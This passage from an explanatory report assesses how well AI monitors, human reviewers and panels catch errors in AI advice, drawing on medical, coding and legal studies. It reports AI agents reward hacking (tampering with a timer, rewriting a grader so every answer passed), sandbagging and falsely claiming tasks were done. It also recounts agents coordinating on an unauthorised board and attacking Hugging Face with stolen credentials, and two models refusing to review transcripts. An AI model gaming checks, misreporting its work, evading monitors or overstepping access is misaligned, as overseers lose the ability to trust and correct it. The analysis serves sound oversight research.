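### Volume, speed and consistency

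The clearest advantage of an AI monitor is that it can read every recommendation. If a pharmacist can check 200 a day, the hospital group would need 50 pharmacists to check all 10,000. An AI monitor can check each one as it arrives and return a verdict while the patient is still in the room.

An AI monitor also doesn't tire or become complacent. If the program sends each recommendation as a separate request, the model handles the thousandth the same way as the first, with no memory of the sound ones before it. The rarity of errors therefore doesn't make it give up too soon, as it did people searching X-ray-like images.

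Even with a fixed standard, an AI monitor can reach different verdicts on the same recommendation, because a language model can respond differently to identical requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this consistency for agents that carry out tasks. The researchers run each task several times, take the share of successes p, calculate (2p − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If the same formula were applied to a monitor, counting flags instead of successes, a recommendation flagged in nine runs out of ten would score 0.64. Across 15 models, the researchers found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

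An AI monitor may also apply a different standard from the one the organisation wrote down. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of AI judges, cites research showing that they frequently apply their own interpretation of the criteria, and a study in which simple changes to the prompt led a safety judge to pass up to 100% of harmful outputs. A hospital that rewords its prompt or switches to a new version of the model should therefore test the monitor again as if it were new. If the criteria omit kidney tests, a consistent monitor may overlook every missing kidney test, whereas a few out of 50 pharmacists would probably have thought of them.

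Some models also become unreliable on long records. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were almost perfect on short transcripts did barely better than chance on long ones, even when they had the information they needed, and nothing in their earlier results predicted this. A hospital would have to test its monitor on records as long as its real patient records.

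Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that a judge that reads transcripts one at a time, even if it reads all of them, misses failures that are visible only across several. Such a judge would have difficulty catching slanted advice, which tends to show only as a pattern over many cases.

### Advice beyond the monitor's knowledge

An AI monitor can't reliably catch an error in expert advice if it lacks the knowledge to recognize it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, notes that a monitor from the same model family as the adviser may share its gaps in knowledge and so miss the same mistakes. Models in general still struggle to judge nuanced clinical outputs, and they sometimes report flaws that aren't there.

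A monitor may need more than factual knowledge. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. With document retrieval, GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4% accuracy, but experienced examiners found "cardinal errors" in the models' practical legal writing. Average scores were 72% for factual correctness and below 40% for legal reasoning. A monitor with the same strengths and weaknesses could confirm that every statute cited in a piece of advice exists and still not notice that the advice misapplies them. Newer models are much stronger than those tested, but an organisation may well use them as advisers too.

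A monitor's reliability depends on its ability relative to the adviser's. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which some agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one, and another model had to flag them. Detection accuracy varied with the relative strength of the two models. An organisation that upgrades its adviser but keeps its old monitor may therefore lose some of its protection.

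AI monitors have particular trouble catching vague advice. The AI judge in the Korean legal study agreed with human evaluators 88.3% of the time, but it sometimes passed generic answers that lacked a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry. A medical equivalent would be passing the advice "monitor kidney function as appropriate" when a pharmacist would want to know which test to run and when.

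Confident claims can get past AI judges as well. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that said they had finished a task when they hadn't. Simple classifiers, which score a transcript by the words in it, found four to eight times as many of these cases as the best AI judge for the same amount of human review. The classifiers might not work elsewhere, because the researchers had calibrated them to that setting. For high-stakes uses, the paper recommends comparing the agent's claim directly with the state of the system. A hospital can do this for some advice. For example, if the adviser says that a blood test is already on order, ordinary software can check the order.

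### The MALT tests and the 2026 rerun

Human reviewers have checked 2,690 of the MALT transcripts and found misbehaviour in 1,676, so researchers can use the checked transcripts to measure both misses and false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. METR had put little effort into the monitors' prompts and expected better ones to help.

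The monitors missed some obvious cases. In one transcript, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster instead tampered with the clock that timed it. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, gave this a score of 0. Its explanation said the agent had made valid improvements without interfering with the timers, which would have reassured anyone who read only the explanation.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran the tests in October 2026 with two of METR's original monitors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging. All of them flagged a case in which OpenAI's o3 had changed the function that graded its work so that every answer passed.

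Newer models may not explain the improvement on reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the rerun, reports that GPT-5 caught 98%, but GPT-5 was already METR's best monitor in 2025. Some of the difference may come from the transcripts each team used, since METR has released only part of the collection to outsiders. METR also warned that its own estimates were noisy because it had few examples of reward hacking.

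The detection rate for sandbagging hardly changed between the two studies and is probably the better guide to how well monitors would catch advice that harms by omission. Even that rate may be optimistic, because METR produced most of its sandbagging examples by instructing a model to underperform and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. METR describes many of the results as obvious, and it found no severe examples that had occurred naturally. Subtle sandbagging might leave no trace in a transcript, and METR advises against relying on this kind of monitoring to catch it.

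Two of the newest models that Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. A hospital could have the same problem with advice about overdoses or controlled drugs, and it would have to decide in advance how to handle a refusal. If the software treats a refusal as a pass, the riskiest recommendations could go through unchecked. Treating each refusal as a flag is safer but gives the reviewers more to read.

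### False alarms and estimates of prevalence

The hospital group's low base rate made most of its monitor's flags false, and an AI monitor that does very well in a test can have the same problem in use. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting misbehaving agents, reports an AI judge with a hit rate of 95.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. About 60% of the judge's flags were correct on the test set, where 8.1% of cases were bad. At the hospital group's base rate of 1%, about 15% of its flags would be correct.

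Real base rates can be closer to the hospital's figure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of overselling success and of evading monitoring each appeared in around 2% of sessions. OpenTools' summary of Hall and Thompson's study gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

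Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested don't look feasible when catching nearly every case is very important, because false alarms multiply as the threshold drops. But they consider the same models extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

Estimating prevalence is easier because nobody needs to know which flags are right. If the monitor's two error rates are known, then

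share harmful = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

The hospital's monitor had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flagged 585 of 10,000 recommendations, or 5.85%. About 85% of those flags were wrong, but the formula still gives the correct rate: (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 1%.

When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can badly distort the estimate. If the true rate were 5.5% and the hospital believed it was 5%, the same flag rate would mean that only 0.4% of recommendations were harmful, rather than 1%. Changes over time are easier to detect. A rise in flags from 5.85% to 7.55% would mean that the harmful share had tripled to 3%, provided that the monitor's error rates had stayed the same. That could warn a hospital that an update had made its adviser worse, but it wouldn't identify the patients at risk.

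Training can reduce false alarms if developers choose the reward well. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors that question other models to uncover hidden behaviours. When they rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but they also had to include models with no hidden behaviours to keep false alarms low. Trained this way, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the larger Opus 4.6 on their combined measure of audit quality, false alarms and realism.

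### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks began communicating through an unauthorised message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what had happened.

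They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in model credits that OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered analysis of the messages. OpenAI's filters against hacking initially interfered with the analysis, and the company had to provide a version of the model without them.

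The AI analysts made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, so the investigators could check only some of it and had to trust much of the rest.

METR also found that the AI analysts often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-looking description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI analyst review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

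A monitor of medical advice could make the same mistake. The adviser's reasoning may show why a test was left out, but it may also contain a persuasive argument for leaving the test out, which the monitor might repeat as its own finding.

The investigators couldn't rule out that their analysts had deliberately misled them, since the analysts and some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They noticed no specific lies but weren't confident that they would have detected any. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. A hospital can check its monitor's work more easily, because a pharmacist can compare one flagged recommendation with the patient's record in a few minutes.

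## Humans and AI compared on the same task

Whether humans or AI monitors do better depends heavily on the task. An AI monitor stopped far more of a coding agent's dangerous commands than people did, but legal examiners have given failing marks to work that an AI judge rated excellent.

### The study of 1,053 testers

The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study each saw one planted command. They didn't know what the study was measuring, and the command didn't run even if they approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in its product's "auto mode", which checks each action before the agent carries it out.

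The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked 6 that it allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

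Adding the testers' checks to the classifier's would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, these testers were asked to review every command, and someone asked about only a few might check more carefully.

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fading attention can explain only a small part of the gap between people and the classifier, because people were already missing about 83% at the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous commands were placed at random points in the session. If they weren't, some of the decline may be because the people who reach 50 prompts tend to be those who click quickly.

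The study is good evidence that people who approve a stream of routine requests will let most obvious dangers through, and that an AI monitor can avoid this. It is much weaker evidence about what an attentive expert can catch, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose and didn't need to know the project to spot such an obvious danger. Knowledge of the project is the main thing a developer has that a classifier may lack.

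The study reports no false-alarm rate for either monitor, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The classifier doesn't seem to block everything, since *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block. It doesn't report how many of those blocks were mistaken.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result while making that product the default, though an outside vendor recorded the testers' choices, which makes the result more credible. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks, including some that Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%. In an earlier Anthropic test on real cases, the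 classifier missed 17%. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that even in the tester study, 11% of the dangerous commands would have got through. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

People checking medical advice seem to do better than 13.6%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers of 46 physicians with and without a language model's advice. Physicians who had answered a question correctly on their own resisted wrong advice about it 64.6% of the time. That figure excludes cases where the physician didn't know the answer, so it overstates how much wrong advice they would catch overall. Resistance fell from 92% to 35% when the wrong advice included a supporting citation.

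### Commands and plans

The form of the approval request probably matters too, since users of Anthropic's agent approve 97% of single commands but reject 39% of plans. A plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas they may learn very little from a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run the file setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind of approval request, a raw command on a single line, is also the least informative.

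The two rates don't prove that people check plans better than commands. Most single commands are safe and deserve approval, whereas a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. To compare how often people catch harmful plans and harmful commands, someone would have to plant both.

A survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that the same person checks some things carefully but not others. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the rest, so knowing about the risk doesn't seem to be enough to make people review closely.

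A one-line drug recommendation with an "accept" button is probably closer to a command than to a plan. A doctor might check it better if it also set out the patient's problem, the tests to do first and the alternatives, but none of these studies tested that.

### Real coding sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

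This comparison is more realistic than the experiment because the users were doing their own work. However, it is weaker evidence that the classifier caused the difference, because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, and people who chose it may have been more experienced or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest projects.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 12 of which contained serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 12. If they flagged 190 sessions in total in manual mode and 500 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. These counts are invented, but Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones, so nobody outside the company can rule out this explanation.

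The grading is also uncertain, because harm is so rare that many of the sessions the model graded as harmful could be false alarms. Errors that differed between the two modes could explain the gap, but errors equally common in both would tend to shrink the ratio between the modes. Manual and auto-mode sessions look different in a transcript, and a grader might or might not treat a user's approval of an action as a sign that the user had asked for it. In the experiment, by contrast, the researchers knew which command was dangerous because they had planted it.

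One bias probably makes auto mode look worse. Its sessions pause less often and may get through more work, so each session has more chances to go wrong.

### Breast-cancer screening in Sweden

Unlike the coding studies, breast cancer screening allows a later check on who was right, because many of the cancers it misses come to light within a couple of years. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening in which AI took over part of the second reading.

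The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to Springer Medicine, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images for the radiologists.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, Lancet, January 2026) gives the final results, which cover interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

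| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Hit rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, the programme found 29% more cancers while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group. Every interval cancer counts as a miss, although some may have grown after the scan.

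The drop in interval cancers from 93 to 82 could easily be chance (the ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18). The trial did show, as it was designed to, that AI support didn't raise the rate by more than 20%. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have appeared after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused trouble. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

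MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with pairs of radiologists. At least one radiologist still read every examination, so the study doesn't show that AI reads mammograms better than a person. A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI as a replacement for radiologists. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists.

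Monitoring an AI adviser is harder than reading mammograms. Both readers of a mammogram look at the original image and answer the same narrow question of whether it shows signs of cancer, but a monitor of advice starts from a finished recommendation that may be persuasive. The screening programme also learns about many of the cancers it missed when they appear later, while harmful advice often leaves no such record.

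### Experts against AI judges

AI does less well in the comparisons closest to advice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, three language models each wrote a legal judgment for a Polish procurement-law exam. The official committee gave the judgments 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o, the AI judge, had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave them 88, 90 and 85. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave each judgment 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each 28.

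The papers looked professional enough that the committee also thought they were correct at first, and found the faults only on closer reading. GPT-4o is an old model, and three papers are a tiny sample. Still, the judge could not tell a hopeless paper from the best of the three, which is a more serious failure than marking generously.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger medical comparison that used newer models. In it, 149 physicians compared four AI systems' answers to questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each physician judged answers to questions in their own specialty. Three of the four systems, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the same pairs of answers.

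The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Averaged over five qualities such as accuracy and completeness, tau between the AI and physician rankings was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the judges into a panel gave −0.067.

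Tau is a coarse measure here because only four systems were ranked, so swapping two neighbours changes it by a third. The physicians also often disagreed with one another. OpenEvidence, whose specialised tool ranked first, ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. The results are a good reason to distrust AI judges as substitutes for specialists, but they can't show that the specialists were right, because the specialists' opinions were the standard.

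Planted errors avoid that problem, and with them the contest is closer. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, asked models to say whether a clinical note contained an error, and set the results beside earlier scores from two doctors:

| Share of notes judged correctly | Exam-style notes | Real hospital notes |
|---|---:|---:|
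| First doctor | 81.3% | 76.0% |
| Second doctor | 68.9% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 72.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5, optimised prompt | 81.6% | 72.9% |

GPT-5 with the better prompt matched the stronger doctor on notes adapted from exam questions, but both doctors beat it on notes from real hospitals. The researchers had optimised the prompt on exam-style notes, which may explain part of the difference. A hospital that tuned its monitor on tidy examples would face the same difficulty. Current models are stronger than GPT-5 and may now match the doctors on real hospital notes.

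Experts and AI judges also flag different kinds of errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared reviews of 100 AI-drafted messages to patients by physicians and two versions of an AI judge. The physicians flagged errors in 57 messages, and the two versions flagged errors in 43 and 36. The physicians recorded more clinical reasoning errors than either version, but about half as many communication and readability errors.

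AI judges can be too strict as well. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), an AI judge rated 44% of 120 clinical answers unsafe, while a majority of the clinicians rated 6.7% unsafe. The judge flagged every answer that the clinicians considered unsafe, but they agreed with only 15% of its flags. Clinicians also reviewed another 46 answers that this judge had rated unsafe and a second AI judge, Claude Sonnet, had rated safe. They considered all 46 safe, so an organisation may be able to fix this fault by changing the model.

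### Which tasks favour which monitor

AI monitors do best when the error is visible in the material they receive and there is a definite right answer. On *MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of medical physics calculations such as radiation doses, five of the models tested caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors, with at most 4% false alarms. Most of the planted errors were large. A hospital could expect AI monitors to be similarly good at checking a dose against a patient's weight. AI also has an advantage when there are many nearly identical items to check, as the tester study found.

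In long documents, AI is better at finding problems, and people are better at judging whether those problems are real. In a machine-learning conference experiment described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. In *PRISM* (2026), the most thorough AI reviewer found 64% of the critical flaws in research papers, while human reviews found 31%. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature journals. They found that AI reviewers raised significant issues more often than the best human reviewer but were correct less often.

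Human experts are better than AI monitors at noticing when something is missing, out of date or wrong for the situation. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave. As with advice, no automatic test can establish whether such an instruction is sound. Completeness and factual correctness made up 24.6% of the concerns raised by people and 5.4% of those raised by AI reviewers. The AI reviewers focused more on surface structure. Three current coding agents, given the whole repository, found only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised.

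That figure exaggerates the gap, since the test gave the agents no credit for valid concerns that no person had raised. A second human reviewer would also have missed some of the first one's concerns. The difference in subject matter is harder to dismiss and fits other evidence. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), physicians consistently flagged notes with subtle inconsistencies of cause and effect, which models often overlooked. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) that AI judges were unreliable on machine-generated advice in regulated fields such as finance, but more reliable on overt harm such as violent content.

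People aren't always better than AI at catching omissions, because some omissions break a rule that software can check. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the work of AI agents that used patient records, including 38 cases with a skipped laboratory check. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38. AI judges combined with a rule-based checker that had the full record caught 97% of planted errors of all kinds. If the missing kidney test is on a list of required tests, a hospital doesn't need a pharmacist to spot it. A pharmacist is more useful when no list covers the case, or when the reason for a test is something the patient mentioned at the counter.

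Some users of Anthropic's classifier already choose what to review themselves based on how serious a mistake would be. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who checks every action by hand when working on production infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health who won't let the agent send messages to other people without approval. These are customer stories on the vendor's own site, and they show where people want control, which may not be where they catch the most errors. Still, these users have better conditions than the testers did, because they review fewer actions, know the systems involved and will have to deal with the consequences.

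## When monitors make the same mistakes

A second monitor is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose a hospital uses one language model to recommend treatments and another to check them, and both have learned the same outdated advice, which omits a kidney test. The monitor will then pass every recommendation that leaves the test out. This can happen without the models deliberately cooperating, and the hospital's records will show only that they agreed.

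### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p1 and p2. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which both accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)).

Here r is the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each judge accepts 10% of false claims, they both accept a given false claim 1% of the time when r is 0 and 4.6% of the time when r is 0.4.

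Two judges can't both be wrong more often than the better judge is. If their error rates are 10% and 5%, they are both wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and at most 5% of the time when they aren't. At 5%, the weaker judge catches none of the better judge's errors.

The same formula shows how much an adviser's agreement with its monitor is worth. Suppose each answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time:

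| | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both right | 81.0% | 84.6% | 90.0% |
| Both wrong | 1.0% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| They disagree | 18.0% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.2% | 10.0% |

If two monitors make independent errors, their agreement cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 1.2%. The chance falls only to 5.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and it stays at 10% if the correlation is perfect. Correlated pairs also disagree less often, so a hospital that took agreement as a sign of quality would choose the pair that catches fewer errors.

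Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same to the user whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. They also show that some disagreement is normal in a reliable panel. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will dissent in about 61% of cases. A panel that disagrees much less often than its members' accuracy predicts may be making the same mistakes, although easy questions can also reduce disagreement.

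When the adviser's errors are rare, even a small correlation between its errors and the monitor's can make the monitor miss many more of them. Suppose an adviser gets 100 of 10,000 cases wrong, and a monitor would misjudge 10% of the same 10,000. If their errors are independent, the monitor misses 10 of the adviser's 100 errors. With a correlation of 0.1 it misses 40, and at about 0.3, the highest correlation these error rates allow, it misses all 100. A monitor's hit rate in a general test may therefore be a poor guide to its hit rate on this adviser's errors.

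### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together once in a million runs. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

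Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

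Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their failure rates if they had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were omissions. The program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so the faults can't be the result of the programmers having had the same teacher.

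Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. The second explanation is worrying in the case of AI advisers, because developers presumably fix the errors that are easiest to notice, so the errors that remain in several companies' models may be the ones that people overlook too.

The experiment used one small program, written mostly by students with little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

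In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against an expected 115. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

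Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But the 387 includes one very bad program with 10,469 failures, and without it the average would have been about 173. Voting removed that program's failures because the other two programs in any trio outvoted it, but the worst trios still failed 419 tests, about as many as most of the faulty programs did alone. A panel of monitors would probably also protect well against one bad member but do little against a mistake that most members make.

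### How much language models' errors overlap

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

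Comparing models with random choice is a weak test, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people fall for them too. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models that came from the same company, and this finding is harder to dismiss. The researchers found the same pattern when 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions matched.

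Models from different companies can give the same wrong answers when both are wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A hospital that buys its adviser and its monitor from different vendors may therefore get much less variety than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to mark the others. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted shared wrong answers as right. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. If a hospital upgrades its adviser but keeps its old monitor, the monitor could likewise flag some of the improvements as errors.

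Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They first needed a measure of similarity that two models wouldn't score highly on just by both being good. Theirs, called CAPA, is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions should agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 89.2% of the time, as in the middle column of the table above, their similarity is (89.2 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.4. On questions with more options, CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it can distinguish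 a confident choice from a near tie.

Nine models judged written answers from 39 models to thousands of hard exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% to 41%).

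Shared false beliefs are enough to produce this favouring, since a judge that holds the same false belief as the model it is judging will mark the answer as correct. Replacing the judge with another company's model helps only if the new judge has different beliefs. Similarity mattered more for the smaller judges, so current models may show less of this bias. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

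Newer models still share many errors. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models released in 2026 with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also made these errors. The study used human ratings as the standard, so some of these errors may only be departures from unwritten conventions that the raters followed.

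*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test that uses riddles from many cultures, found that two AI judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. They were too lenient with the strongest models, and both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. If medical monitors behave the same way, they will be most lenient with the strongest advisers, which are the ones hospitals are most likely to buy.

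### The effective number of monitors

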